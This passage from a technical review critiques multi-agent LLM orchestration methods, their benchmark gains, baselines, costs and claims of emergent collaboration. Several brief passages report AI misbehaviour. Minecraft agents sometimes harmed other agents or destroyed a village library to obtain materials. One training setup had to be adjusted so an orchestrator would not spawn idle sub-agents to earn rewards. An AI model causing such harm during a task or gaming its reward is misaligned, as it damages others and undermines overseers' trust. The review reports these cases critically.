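|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call to Llama-3.1-8B | 0.000 | 0.525 | 0.462 | 0.699 | 0.421 |
| Self-Refine, same model | 0.475 | 0.260 | 0.541 | 0.602 | 0.470 |
| AFlow, same model | 0.290 | 0.500 | 0.636 | 0.719 | 0.536 |
| Puppeteer, mono, early | 0.247 | 0.450 | 0.698 | 0.632 | 0.507 |
| Puppeteer, mono, late | 0.480 | 0.520 | 0.725 | 0.734 | 0.615 |
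| Puppeteer, mixed, early | 0.560 | 0.570 | 0.665 | 0.714 | 0.627 |
| Puppeteer, mixed, late | 0.540 | 0.630 | 0.627 | 0.733 | 0.632 |

The mixed team improved only from 0.627 to 0.632, and it got worse on arithmetic and software. Some of these changes are probably noise. If each phase covered about 100 of the 200 tasks, the drop on arithmetic is two questions. Chance alone would often produce a difference of five points in either direction. The mono team improved much more, from 0.507 to 0.615, though it had more room to improve.

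On average, a mixed team does better than a team built on one model, and Dang and colleagues conclude that this is probably because different models complement one another. In both pools, however, the mixed team's lead comes from the two datasets with short, definite answers, and the single-model team scores higher on software and on writing. The majority vote may be the reason, since it works best when answers are easy to compare, and voters that run on different models are less likely to share a mistake. The experiments do not separate this effect from any skill in choosing agents.

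### Against one agent

The improvement from early to late shows that training works, but not that the team is worth having, because an untrained orchestrator can be worse than no orchestrator. On MMLU-Pro, which uses multiple-choice questions, training only brought the team back to about the score of a single call. One call to Llama-3.1-405B scored 0.760, while the mono team built on that model scored 0.691 early in training and 0.760 late. With the small model, one call scored 0.525, and the team scored 0.450 early and 0.520 late.

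A later experiment with a different trained orchestrator found a similar gap between the team's gain during training and its lead over its best member. *Disentangling Intrinsic Importance from Emergent Structure in Multi-Expert Orchestration* (2026) lists the team's scores after each of five rounds of training, beside those of its three member models. On the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, the team rose from 61.1% to 82.7%, a gain of 21.6 points, but this was only 4.5 points above the best single model's 78.2%. On school maths, the two differences were 24.9 and 4.0 points. The team was far ahead of its best member only on short programming problems, where it scored 88.4% against 72.4%.

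Puppeteer's mixed teams are harder to judge in this way because the published table has single-call scores for only three of the eight large models and three of the six small ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, are in the large pool but have no single-call scores. Readers therefore can't tell whether the mixed team's 0.830 on MMLU-Pro beats its strongest member's score.

AFlow is the strongest baseline in the table. Dang and colleagues list it as a single-agent method, which is debatable because it runs one model through several calls in a workflow chosen by a search. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) counts it as an automatically designed multi-agent system. The paper compares AFlow and five other such systems with a single model that answers five times and takes the majority answer. One of the six systems had an orchestrator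 trained by reinforcement learning. The single model usually did as well or better, often at less than a tenth of the cost, and the multi-agent systems did better mainly on very hard maths and with the strongest models. The paper did not test Puppeteer, but its results suggest that AFlow is a weaker baseline than its place in the table implies. Dang and colleagues did not include the five-answer baseline.

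Another reason to want a stronger single agent in the mono experiments is that every agent there runs on the same model, so the orchestrator is in effect choosing which prompt and tools that model gets next. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* argues that a single conversation can often reproduce such a team. The argument applies to Puppeteer too, though not exactly, because Puppeteer's orchestrator is a separate model and each agent may see only part of the state. A natural test would have the trained orchestrator pick prompts and tools for one agent that keeps its whole history. If that agent scored as high as the team, the benefit would come from the choice of prompts, and the division into agents would add nothing.

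### Large numbers and the code interpreter

In the large pool, the trained mono team beat a single call to the same model by 0.167 on average. About 70% of that lead (0.119) came from GSM-Hard, an arithmetic benchmark, and none came from MMLU-Pro.

*PAL* (2022) introduced GSM-Hard by replacing the numbers in ordinary school math problems with much larger ones. The reasoning is no harder, but the arithmetic is hard to do without a calculator. Showing a model worked examples with larger numbers raised its score only from 23.3% to 23.8%. Some of Puppeteer's agents can run Python, which makes the arithmetic trivial, but the single calls had no such tool.

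Other researchers have measured how much the interpreter alone helps a single model. In *Program of Equations Thoughts to Solve Algebra Word Problems* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B scored 42.2% on GSM-Hard when it reasoned in words and 61.1% when it wrote programs that a computer ran. GPT-3.5 rose from 45.7% to 66.3%, and Llama3-8B from 38.7% to 44.5%.

Puppeteer's arithmetic scores look less impressive beside these results. The trained mixed team from the small pool scored 54%, less than Qwen-2.5-7B, one of the pool's six models, scored with an interpreter. The trained team from the large pool scored 70%, and GPT-3.5, which is older and weaker than any model in that pool, came within four points of it. The comparison is rough because the papers differ in prompts, question samples and marking, and the equations paper also took a majority vote over several programs. But the interpreter could plausibly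 explain most of the gain on this dataset. Dang and colleagues ran neither the team without the interpreter nor one agent with it, and either test would have settled the question.

The single-call scores are also suspiciously low. Llama-3.1-8B got nothing right and GPT-4-Turbo scored 27.5%. In *Steering Large Language Models between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning* (2024), the older GPT-3.5 scored 60% when given only the question, 56% when told to reason in text and 67% with code. Llama-3.1-8B reached 47.5% in the same table when Self-Refine had it criticise its own work. Better arithmetic is unlikely to explain such a large gain. A more likely cause is the prompt or the way the system extracted the final answer, though the published results don't settle it.

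If one call to Llama-3.1-405B had scored 0.525 on GSM-Hard, as Self-Refine did with the same model, the mono team's average lead over a single call would shrink from 0.167 to 0.070. Most of the remaining lead would come from software, where the trained mono team scored 0.770 against 0.606 for one call and 0.648 for AFlow. An interpreter for large sums cannot explain that result, so it is the paper's best evidence that choosing agents well is useful.

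### Cheaper than what?

Token use fell during training in almost all settings, and Dang and colleagues take this as evidence that better results need not cost more. In the large pool, the orchestrator learned to stop earlier and so called fewer agents. In the small pool, the number of agents stayed about the same, and the savings came from choosing cheaper ones. Dang and colleagues attribute the difference to weak models needing more steps to reach a reliable answer. The small mono team had no cheaper model to switch to, and its token use did not clearly fall on some datasets. The agent graphs also became denser and more cyclic during training.

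All of these savings are relative to the same system earlier in its training, which is a fair way to measure the effect of the cost penalty in the reward. A user choosing between Puppeteer and a single model would need to know how many tokens each uses per task, but the published comparison with the baselines covers only accuracy.

With up to four steps on each of up to three parallel paths, a run can involve twelve agent calls, where a bare model makes one. A system that halved its calls from twelve to six would still make six times as many as the bare model. The 70-billion-parameter orchestrator also has to read the state before every choice. It is five times the size of the largest agent in the small pool, so a full account of the compute would have to include its work.

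A trained orchestrator can outperform simpler methods even when researchers count the cost. *LAMaS* (2026) describes a later orchestrator that was 3.9 points more accurate on school maths than a single agent with tools, and also cheaper and faster. Sampling one model repeatedly cost more than LAMaS on all four of its benchmarks, yet was 9.2 points less accurate on programming and 7.6 points less accurate on MMLU-Pro. This result comes from the system's own designers and conflicts with that of Jwalapuram and colleagues, who found repeated sampling hard to beat. Still, a claim of lower cost needs this kind of comparison to support it.

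### Four steps at most

For the main experiments, Dang and colleagues list in the text an episode length of four steps and up to three parallel explorations, but one figure caption gives a default width of 4 and depth of 2. Under either description, no chain of agents was longer than four activations for any task in the two tables.

Dang and colleagues also varied the limits and found that the default gave the best balance. Longer chains and wider searches used more compute and sometimes lowered accuracy. This is unsurprising on these datasets, because a school arithmetic problem or a multiple-choice question rarely needs five agents in sequence. The finding provides little evidence about long tasks in which each step depends on the one before. Dang and colleagues suspect that the limit was too tight for weaker models, which may need longer sequences and more use of tools.

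The only long example is a demonstration in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent does chores through text commands. The chain could run to 50 steps, and every agent used GPT-4o-mini. There were no parallel paths because the simulator allows only one action at a time. Dang and colleagues show the system carrying out a single task. This shows that the loop can run for longer, but they report no success rate and no comparison with one agent.

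The reward might cause trouble at that length too. With the published $\lambda$ and $\gamma$, $F = 1$ and $\varphi = 50$, a correct run of 50 steps has a return of about −0.83 at the first step, while a run that gives up after one step has a return of about −0.002. An orchestrator that maximised this reward would learn to abandon any task that needed 50 steps. A smaller $\lambda$ would fix this, and Dang and colleagues may have changed it for the demonstration, but the penalty has to change with the length of the task.

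Credit also gets harder to assign as the number of choices grows. When four choices share one return, 200 tasks may be enough to show which ones matter, but when 50 share it, each contributes little to the outcome and its effect is much harder to detect. *E³-Orch* (2026), which describes a later trained orchestrator, gives this as one reason learning to orchestrate over long horizons remains difficult, and assigns credit to intermediate milestones instead.

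## Other rules for deciding who acts next

Puppeteer's orchestrator chooses the next agent each time an agent finishes acting, while AgentVerse changes its team only between rounds. Other systems fix the whole order before the first agent starts. Fixing the order in advance leaves time to search for a good one and test it, but the order can't then change in response to surprises during the run, such as a failed test.

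### Before the run: searching for a workflow

*AFlow* (2024) searches for a workflow, which it defines as a series of language model calls joined by code that sets their order and can include conditions. To shorten the search, it starts with ready-made groups of calls, called operators, such as "Review & Revise". *A^2Flow* (2025), which describes a successor, writes candidate workflows as tuples $(P_1, \dots, P_n, E, O_1, \dots, O_n)$ of prompts, edges and operators.

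The number of possible workflows is unlimited, so AFlow uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of options and spends more trials on branches that have done well. The system picks a promising workflow from the tree, and a language model proposes a change to it. The system then runs the new version on sample questions and records its score, which guides the next pick. For the date program, the first workflow might just ask for the code. If adding a call to review the code raises the score, later changes build on that version.

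*Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025) describes an AFlow run with at most 20 search rounds that cost about $44 and produced one Python script. AFlow then uses the same script for every question of that type. *FlowScout* (2026) applies the same kind of search to workflows that use tools. It compares the tool calls in each run with a correct sequence to find the node that needs editing.

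*COLLATOR* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested AFlow on six benchmarks of maths, multiple-choice questions and short programs, where it averaged 85.3%. A single agent scored 74.0% when it answered directly, 85.6% when it reasoned step by step, and 86.8% when it also took a majority vote over several attempts. On these tasks, the searched workflow was no better than asking one model to reason, which is consistent with Jwalapuram and colleagues' findings.

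### Before the run: a new graph for each task

*Dynamic Generation of Multi LLM Agents Communication Topologies with Graph Diffusion Models* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a diffusion model to generate a graph for each task. Diffusion models are best known for making images, but this one learns to turn random noise into a set of arrows between agents, in small steps. At each step, a small proxy model predicts how accurate a candidate graph would be and how much it would cost to run, and these predictions guide the next step. The system can therefore compare many graphs without running any agents, but its choice depends on how good the predictions are. Jiang and colleagues report that the resulting graphs are sparse and significantly outperform those of existing methods.

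AdaptOrch, a system by Yu (2026), in *AdaptOrch*, chooses among four shapes with a rule simple enough to follow by hand. A model splits the task into subtasks, lists the dependencies between them, and rates how closely each dependent subtask is tied to the one before it, from 0 to 1. A program computes the average rating and the width, which is the largest number of subtasks that don't depend on one another. It then takes the first rule that applies:

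1. If there are no dependencies, all subtasks run at once.
2. If the width is one, they run as a chain.
3. If the average rating is above 0.6 and there are more than five subtasks, a lead agent delegates them.
4. If the width is more than half the number of subtasks and the average rating is at most 0.6, all subtasks run at once.
5. Otherwise, the subtasks run in layers, with each layer waiting for the one before.

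Suppose the date program has three functions to write and a fourth subtask that joins them. The width is three out of four. If the model rates the dependencies 0.7, rule 5 applies, and the joining agent waits for the functions. If it rates them 0.3, rule 4 applies, and the joining agent starts before there is anything to join. When the outputs disagree, AdaptOrch raises the rating by 0.2 and chooses again, so starting from 0.3 it would take two reruns to reach the right order.

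Yu reports improvements of 12% to 23% over teams that always use one shape, on software repair, science questions and retrieval. The baselines are other teams, so these results don't show an advantage over one agent. Yu also derives that, for typical coding tasks, the choice of shape accounts for at least 20 times as much variance in performance as the choice of model. But the proof uses running times for the variance due to shape and benchmark scores for the variance due to model, so the ratio compares speed with accuracy.

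### Each round: matching needs with offers

DyTopo, the system in Lu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *DyTopo*, redraws its graph in every round. A manager sets a goal for the round, and every worker then writes a message, a short description of what it needs, and another of what it can offer. A small language model turns each description into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. If $\hat{q}_i$ is the vector for agent $i$'s need and $\hat{k}_j$ the vector for agent $j$'s offer, both scaled to length one, then agent $i$ receives agent $j$'s message when

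$$\hat{q}_i \cdot \hat{k}_j > \tau$$

where $\tau$ is a fixed threshold. The messages arrive in the next round, so two agents can receive each other's work, and the graph may contain cycles. The manager ends the run when it judges the task complete.

In one published run, the agents had to write functions that check for and create palindromes. In the first round, the developer requested an algorithm and the researcher offered some, for a match score of 0.52. In the second, the tester requested the developer's code, and the score was 0.77. All the workers act in every round in a fixed order, so the rule decides only who reads whose work.

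Lu and colleagues tested DyTopo with four models on four benchmarks, comparing it with a single model call, four agents that didn't communicate, a random graph, and AgentScope, a framework whose agents speak in a fixed order. DyTopo beat the best of these in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by 0.9 to 17.1 points and 6.1 on average. The two largest gains were on mathematics, where the samples were small, and the 17.1-point gain amounts to 12 problems out of 70.

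The scores also depend heavily on the threshold $\tau$. Lu and colleagues varied it from 0.1 to 0.9 for one of the models. The best scores came at 0.3 for competition programming and 0.4 for olympiad maths, and these are the scores in the main results. With 0.4 for both, the programming score would have been 47.4%, below AgentScope's 48.4%.

On HumanEval, with the same model, DyTopo used 9,453 tokens per problem and AgentScope used 19,520. Lu and colleagues attribute the reduction to early stopping and sparse routing, but nearly all of it came from early stopping. DyTopo stopped after 2.6 rounds on average, while AgentScope always ran for five. Per round, DyTopo used about 3,600 tokens, AgentScope 3,900 and the random graph 3,200. A single call used 635 tokens and solved 86.6% of the problems, against DyTopo's 92.1%, so DyTopo used about 15 times as many tokens to solve about nine more of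 the 164 problems.

### Each step: a model picks the next speaker

AutoGen is an open-source library for building conversations between agents. In its group chat, a manager repeatedly selects a speaker, collects that agent's reply and sends it to everyone (Wu, Bansal and colleagues, *AutoGen*, 2023). The manager usually selects the speaker by calling a language model. According to *ConvoGen* (2025), which uses the library to generate dialogues, the model sees the conversation so far and each agent's name and description. Developers can instead write their own rule or have the agents take turns (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026).

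Every agent receives every message, so the choice of speaker changes the order of the work but hardly changes the agent graph, in which almost every agent is connected to every other.

In a 2023 pilot on 12 hand-written tasks, Wu and colleagues compared two prompts for the manager. The prompt that presented the choice as a role-playing game often led to more successes and fewer model calls than the one based only on the task. The pilot did not compare the manager with other ways of choosing the next agent.

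Wu and colleagues also tried a simple trigger in ALFWorld, the simulated household that Dang and colleagues later used. Two agents, a planner and an actor, sometimes kept repeating the same mistake. At early signs of repetition, a third agent stepped in with a reminder, such as that an agent must pick up an object before examining it. On 134 tasks, this improved performance by 15% on average over the pair alone.

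### Keeping a written ledger

Magentic-One, a Microsoft system built on AutoGen, checks for this kind of repetition at every step. Its orchestrator directs four workers, which browse the web, read files, write code and run it. In *Magentic-One* (2024), Fourney, Bansal and colleagues tested the system on questions such as which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east.

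The orchestrator first writes a task ledger. It lists the facts it already has, the facts to look up (here, the cities), the facts to work out (their positions) and some educated guesses. It then reads the descriptions of its workers and writes a plan. Before each activation it fills in a second document, the progress ledger, by answering five questions:

- Is the task complete?
- Is the team repeating itself?
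- Is it making progress?
- Which agent should act next?
- What instruction should that agent receive?

A counter goes up whenever the team is looping or making no progress. Once it passes two, the orchestrator writes down what went wrong and what it has learned, revises the facts and the plan, and clears every agent's memory. This solves the problem of an orchestrator that keeps calling the coder because its state doesn't record that the last repair failed. But each new attempt then relies on the ledger for what earlier attempts learned, so it may have to rediscover anything the ledger leaves out.

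In 2024, Magentic-One with GPT-4o and o1-preview correctly answered 38% of the test questions in GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web browsing, files and code. The best system on the public leaderboard scored 40.5%, GPT-4 with plugins scored 14.6%, and people scored 92%. These comparisons don't include a single agent with the same tools and models.

A better test of the rule itself replaced the orchestrator with AutoGen's speaker selection and kept the same workers. The number of correct answers on the GAIA validation questions fell by 31%. The replacement removed the ledgers, the plan, the loop detection and the written instructions together, so the test doesn't show which of them mattered.

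Fourney and colleagues suggest that this machinery helps on long tasks and hurts on short ones. Their results on AssistantBench, a set of web research questions, fit that idea, since the agent team trailed the best earlier system on easy questions and led it on hard ones. The GAIA results show the opposite pattern. The version with o1-preview was 1.1 points ahead of the leader on the easiest level and 3.6 points behind on the hardest, though the second gap is only about two questions.

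*MechMath Agent Team* (2026) describes a team of mathematical research agents whose ledger has a stricter format. Each entry has an identifier, a description, an owner and a status, and a program checks that every pending item has an owner. The program can't verify that the work is correct, but the fixed fields make it harder for an agent to report vague progress.

### Letting agents pass the work on

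Magentic-One's orchestrator makes every assignment, whereas an AgentNet agent that receives a request can carry it out, split it or forward it to another agent. Peng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination*, compared AgentNet with a central controller and with mixtures of the two, in which a coordinator divides the task and randomly sends each part to AgentNet or the central controller. All versions used the same model and the same five agents.

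In five of six settings, some mixture had a higher average accuracy than both pure systems, which is about what chance alone would produce. Peng and colleagues tested 13 mixtures and only two pure systems. If all 15 were equally good and differed only by luck, a mixture would come first 13 times out of 15, or in about five settings out of six. The more useful result is that no single mixture was best across all the subjects.

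### Scoring agents and dropping the weak ones

A system can also start with many agents and stop calling the ones that contribute little. DyLAN, an early example from 2023, runs in rounds, and in each round the agents read the previous round's answers before giving their own. Partway through, a language model ranks the answers, and only the agents that gave the best ones continue. The run ends early if more than two thirds of the agents agree.

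DyLAN can also score the agents after a run, to choose a better team for later tasks. Each agent rates the answers it read, with ratings that add up to one. The agents that gave the final answer start with equal shares of the credit, which then flows backwards:

$$I_i = \sum_j w_{ij} I_j$$

Here $I_i$ is the score of agent $i$ in one round, and $w_{ij}$ is the rating it received from agent $j$ in the next round. Suppose two agents gave the final answer, so each starts with 0.5, and they rated the coder's earlier answer 0.8 and 0.6. The coder then scores $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.7$. These scores depend on the agents' opinions of one another, so a confident wrong answer can get a high score.

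Later methods of this kind include AgentPrune, which removes messages of little value, and AgentDropout, which removes agents. In tests by Chen, Liu and colleagues, AgentPrune averaged 88.1% accuracy and AgentDropout 87.5%, compared with 88.1% for a team with random connections and 88.4% for a fully connected one. Pruning didn't improve accuracy in these tests, so the reason to use it would have to be saving tokens.

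### One reward for many choices

Researchers who train an orchestrator must decide which of its choices deserve credit for a good result. Puppeteer's training gives almost equal credit to every choice in a run. A counterfactual method changes one choice, runs the task again and compares the two results.

COLLATOR's orchestrator writes a complete plan before the run. The plan lists the agents, gives each one a duty and a small, medium or large model, and states whose output each agent will read. Agents can read only the output of earlier steps, so the graph has no cycles. After the run, the system computes a reward $R$ that rises with success and falls with the tokens used and the size of the graph. It then makes one of three edits to the plan: it deletes an arrow, replaces a specific duty with a generic one, or swaps a model for the next smaller one. For a task $x$, a plan $y$ and an edited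 plan $\tilde{y}$, the credit is

$$\Delta R = R(x, y) - R(x, \tilde{y})$$

Suppose the plan for the date program includes an arrow that lets the tester read the coder's output, and the plan gets a reward of 2.0. Without that arrow, the tester has nothing to test, a bug survives, and the reward drops to 0.8. Because the arrow raises the reward by 1.2, training makes the orchestrator more likely to write it. This signal applies only to the words that describe the arrow. If the reward had been higher without the arrow, training would have made the orchestrator less likely to write it.

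COLLATOR averaged 90.7% on the six benchmarks, against 88.5% for the best fixed team and 86.8% for the single agent with a majority vote. Most of the improvement came from ordinary reinforcement learning with a single reward per run, which raised accuracy by 6 to 12 points on the three benchmarks where Chen, Liu and colleagues measured the training stages separately. Counterfactual credit added another 0.8 to 1.2 points and cut the tokens used by 10% to 32%, but training took 22% more tokens. Its main benefit so far is therefore plans that use fewer tokens. Accuracy is also sensitive to the weight of the counterfactual signal, falling by 6 to 9 points when that weight was doubled.

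Changing one thing at a time can be misleading when two parts of a plan do the same job. Suppose the last agent reads reports from two testers, and either report would reveal the bug. Deleting either arrow changes only the cost, so each looks worthless, but deleting both would let the bug through. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, avoids this problem by averaging an agent's contribution over every order in which the agents could have joined the team. It gives each tester half the credit. Calculating it exactly requires a result for every possible subset of the team, or 1,024 runs for ten agents. Zhang lists one method, SHARP, that assigns credit to agents this way, and another, C3, that estimates the counterfactual value of single messages.

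### How long the tasks were

The table compares the main designs, including the two from earlier sections. "Cycles" refers to the folded agent graph.

| System | Time of decision | State it reads | Cycles | Trained part | Longest task tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFlow | Before any run, once per type of task | Scores of earlier candidates | If the script loops | None | One benchmark question per run |
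| AdaptOrch | Before each run | Subtasks and their dependencies | No | None | Software repairs, typically at most 6 subtasks |
| COLLATOR | Before each run | Task description | No | Orchestrator | One question per run; 4 steps in the printed example |
| DyLAN | Each round | Answers from the last round | Yes | None | One question, a few rounds |
| AgentVerse | Each round | Evaluator's advice | Yes | None | 10 tool iterations per expert in a round |
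| DyTopo | Each round | Needs and offers | Yes | None | 10 rounds |
| AutoGen group chat | Each activation | Conversation so far | Yes | None | GAIA questions, in Magentic-One's comparison |
| Magentic-One | Each activation | Ledgers and conversation | Yes | None | Web research that takes a person several minutes |
| Puppeteer | Each activation | Task state | Yes | Orchestrator | 4 steps; 50 in one demonstration |

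The last column mixes units because the designers measured different things. None of these tests comes near a task with hundreds of dependent steps, and Chen, Liu and colleagues say COLLATOR has not yet been tried on long tasks that use tools. Longer runs didn't always help. When Lu and colleagues ran DyTopo for a fixed number of rounds, its HumanEval score peaked at five rounds and then fell slightly, while its score on harder maths peaked at nine.

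Zhang finds that academic methods for training such teams mostly use runs of 10 to 100 steps. The longest published runs come from the Chinese company Moonshot, whose Kimi K2.5 model directs up to 100 sub-agents over up to 1,500 steps, and whose later K2.6 directs up to 300 over 4,000 steps. Moonshot trained K2.5's orchestrator with extra rewards for parallel speed and for sub-agents that finish their work. It reduced both rewards to zero during training so that the model would not learn to create idle sub-agents just to earn them.

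Those totals count the steps of all the sub-agents together. If 100 sub-agents shared 1,500 steps equally, each would take 15, and 300 sub-agents sharing 4,000 would take about 13 each. The steps may be divided unevenly, and some sub-agents may wait for others, but the totals alone don't show that these runs had a long horizon.

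## Collaboration that nobody scripted

The rules in the earlier sections determine which agent acts next, but not how agents treat one another while sharing a job. Some researchers report that agents help each other, yield to criticism and divide the work without being told to. These patterns of interaction are called emergent because no prompt or program specified them. If they improve the work, a single agent taking on each role in turn might not be able to reproduce that benefit.

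### Three kinds of behaviour in Minecraft

Chen and colleagues had small groups of AgentVerse agents craft items together in Minecraft, a game in which players gather raw materials and turn them into objects. They switched off recruitment and described every agent as an experienced Minecraft player. As in the tool tasks, the agents talked in a fixed order until they agreed, and another agent wrote out the assignments. Copies of Voyager, an existing Minecraft agent running on GPT-4, carried out the assignments, and the evaluation took their inventories into account.

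Volunteer behaviour covers offers of time, materials and help. In one game, Alice proposed to collect the sugar cane for making paper while Bob waited, but Bob suggested they both collect it. When Alice had the sugar cane and Bob had the crafting table, Alice offered to drop the cane on the ground for Bob. In another game, Alice and Bob finished their own jobs and offered to help Charlie, which still needed more leather.

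Chen and colleagues call it "conformity behaviour" when an agent returns to the shared goal after criticism. An agent named Charlie started crafting items that the task didn't need, the other two agents objected, and Charlie admitted the mistake and went back to work. Agents also showed destructive behaviour, occasionally harming another agent or destroying a whole village library to get materials instead of gathering them.

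Chen and colleagues chose these examples and don't report how often each behaviour occurred. The set-up also explains some of them. The agents had to discuss who would do what until they agreed, so an offer to help was one of the few useful things they could say. Destroying a library doesn't require a group, and a single Voyager agent sent to fetch books might have done the same. Conformity helps only when the critics are right, and in the maths tests it led GPT-3.5 agents to give up correct answers.

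### How Puppeteer's graphs changed in training

Dang and colleagues measured how Puppeteer's agent graphs changed during training. The graphs became steadily denser, meaning that agents were more connected to one another. Work became concentrated in a few "hub" agents that the orchestrator called repeatedly, especially in the pool of large models. Cycles also became more common. In one example, an early run had several separate chains, while a late run had fewer paths and some cycles. In another, an exchange between two agents was replaced by one agent that continued reasoning alone.

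Dang and colleagues interpret the cycles as agents checking and refining one another's work. Simpler causes could produce much of the same pattern. Density is usually the number of arrows divided by the number possible between the agents in the graph. A chain of $n$ different agents has $n-1$ of $n(n-1)$ possible arrows, so its density is $1/n$. Shortening the chain from four agents to two therefore doubles its density, from 0.25 to 0.5, although no agent gains a partner. Puppeteer's reward penalizes every step, and in the large pool the orchestrator did learn to use fewer agents. If Dang and colleagues counted possible arrows across the whole pool instead, shorter runs would lower the density, and the rise would need another explanation.

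A charge for length can't explain the cycles, because shorter runs leave less room for them. Repeated use of a few favourites can. Suppose an orchestrator picks four agents at random from a pool of $k$, never the same one twice in a row. The chance that the run returns to an earlier agent, and so forms a cycle, is

$$1 - \frac{(k-2)(k-3)}{(k-1)^2}$$

This is 31% for ten agents, 63% for five and 100% for three. An orchestrator that narrows its choice from ten agents to three would produce many more cycles even if it ignored the state of the task. Narrowing the choice may still be a useful skill, since some agents are better than others, but it doesn't show that the agents benefit from one another. The fairest control would shuffle the order of agents within each run, keep everything else the same, and count the remaining cycles. The example in which two agents became one is, if anything, evidence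 that training removed some of the collaboration.

Cycles do not reliably improve the results either. Fei, Guo and Xiao (2026), in *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow*, built teams modelled on historical governments and ran each with three language models. One design, based on China's Tang dynasty, has a reviewer that can send a plan back for revision. With MiniMax M2.5 it completed 88.2% of tasks, compared with 31.1% for a single agent. With Gemini 2.5 Flash it completed 27.2%, compared with 63.8% for a single agent, and with Kimi K2.5 the two were nearly equal, at 21.6% and 21.7%. Fei and colleagues report that such a loop can fail when the reviewer keeps rejecting the work until the step budget runs out.

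### What would count as evidence

A pattern has to recur to count as emergent, so a claim of emergence should report how often the pattern occurs. It also needs a control in which the agents can't influence one another, or in which the researcher has shuffled the records to break any link between them. If the claim is that collaboration helps, the gain should disappear when the agents can't interact.

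Few studies of simulated societies meet even looser standards. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) audits 576 such simulations from 350 papers against six criteria, including whether the prompt dictates the outcome and whether the model can guess what the experiment is for. Of these, 91.1% failed at least one. In one of the paper's five reproductions, the share of agents who believed a fake news story fell from 56% to 33% when the prompt no longer told them to show confirmation bias. In another, agents formed "balanced" sets of friends and enemies 61% of the time when they saw everyone's relationships, but 34% when they had to infer them from conversation. A third result, about how social networks grow, held up after the redesign. Language models did some of the marking and agreed only moderately with people. The criteria concern claims about human societies, but prompts can also dictate the outcome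 in working teams of agents.

*Interaction Theater* (Shekkizhar and Earle, 2026) analysed 3.5 million comments on Moltbook, a social network on which only AI agents post. It found that 65% of the comments shared no distinctive vocabulary with the post above them and only 5% belonged to a threaded conversation, although the site looks full of discussion. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) found that no agent on the site kept its influence for long and that no stable consensus formed. Agents on Moltbook have no common task, so these results are weak evidence about teams that do, but they show that putting many agents in contact isn't enough to produce collaboration.

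### Ten agents and a hidden number

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) reports one of the more careful tests, a game in which agents cannot talk. Each of ten GPT-4.1 agents names a number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten start at 25 and then drop to 12, the total goes from 250 to 120. As long as they all guess the same number, the total is a multiple of ten, so they can never reach a target of 127. Some agents have to guess higher than others, and they aren't told which.

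Riedl looked for synergy, which is information that two agents' guesses provide together but neither provides alone. Suppose two people each toss a coin and a light comes on if the results differ. One coin tells you nothing about the light, but both together tell you everything, which is one bit of synergy. For agents $i$ and $j$, Riedl splits the information that their current guesses $X_i$ and $X_j$ carry about their next pair of guesses, $T_{ij}$, into four parts:

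$$I(\{X_i, X_j\}; T_{ij}) = UI_i + UI_j + Red_{ij} + Syn_{ij}$$

$UI_i$ and $UI_j$ are the information that only that agent provides, $Red_{ij}$ is the information that either would provide, and $Syn_{ij}$ is the synergy. Small samples make these estimates too high. Riedl therefore shuffled the records in blocks of rounds, which breaks longer links over time, and compared the real value with the values from the shuffled records. Riedl also swapped guesses among agents within a round to test whether particular agents had kept particular roles.

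Riedl ran 200 games with each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended a binary search, guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The second added a persona, such as a quantum computing engineer. The third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might guess. The table gives p-values, the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no effect.

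| Prompt | Synergy, after removing time trends | Synergy beyond what independent binary searchers would show | Three agents' guesses predict the group's next error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.0004 | 0.999 | 0.974 |
| Persona | 0.000003 | 0.896 | 0.846 |
| Persona, and think about others | 0.991 | 0.025 | below 10⁻¹³ |

The first two columns conflict. Riedl trusts the stricter comparison, because agents that react separately to the same feedback can look coordinated, and attributes the 0.991 to sparse data. But 0.025 would not be significant after a standard correction for testing three prompts. The last column is much stronger evidence that the agents in the third group acted in step. Even in that group, three agents predicted the error no better than the best pair among them, so the alignment is between pairs.

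The third prompt also told each agent to consider others' roles and "adapt your own adjustment to complement the group", although no prompt said which agent should guess high. Success rates did not differ significantly between the three prompts, and the estimated benefit through synergy was borderline significant (p = 0.053). In earlier trials, each extra agent reduced the odds of success by about 8%. Riedl did not set out to show that a team beats one agent, and the game provides no evidence that it does.

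### A message board without instructions

Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, compared agents that could exchange messages with agents that could not. Five copies of the same model each had to predict the outputs of eight hidden mathematical functions, and could test each function on only eight inputs. All five had the same functions but didn't know it. Each agent worked in a private workspace and had its own score. For the agents that could exchange messages, the prompt mentioned a shared message board and the tools for using it, but not other agents or cooperation.

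Whether agents used the board depended on the model. Across 13 models, those that did better alone tended to post more. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra posted about 35 messages per run, while GPT-6 Luna and Anthropic's Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 posted none. Only three models improved much with the board. On a scale where 1 is perfect and a predictor that always answers zero gets 0.5, Google's Argon 4 rose from 0.629 to 0.943 with about 29 messages. GPT-6.1 Sol gained 0.113 and GPT-6 Astra 0.104. Astra posted more than Argon but gained about a third as much, so the number of messages is a poor guide to their value.

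Here the gain clearly comes from the interaction, since the isolated agents had the same tasks and the same number of tests. The agents probably gained by pooling their data, because five agents with eight observations each have up to 40 between them if they choose different inputs. One agent allowed 40 tests would have as much data, so the result shows that sharing can recover information the set-up had divided among the agents, but not that five agents are better than one with all the information.

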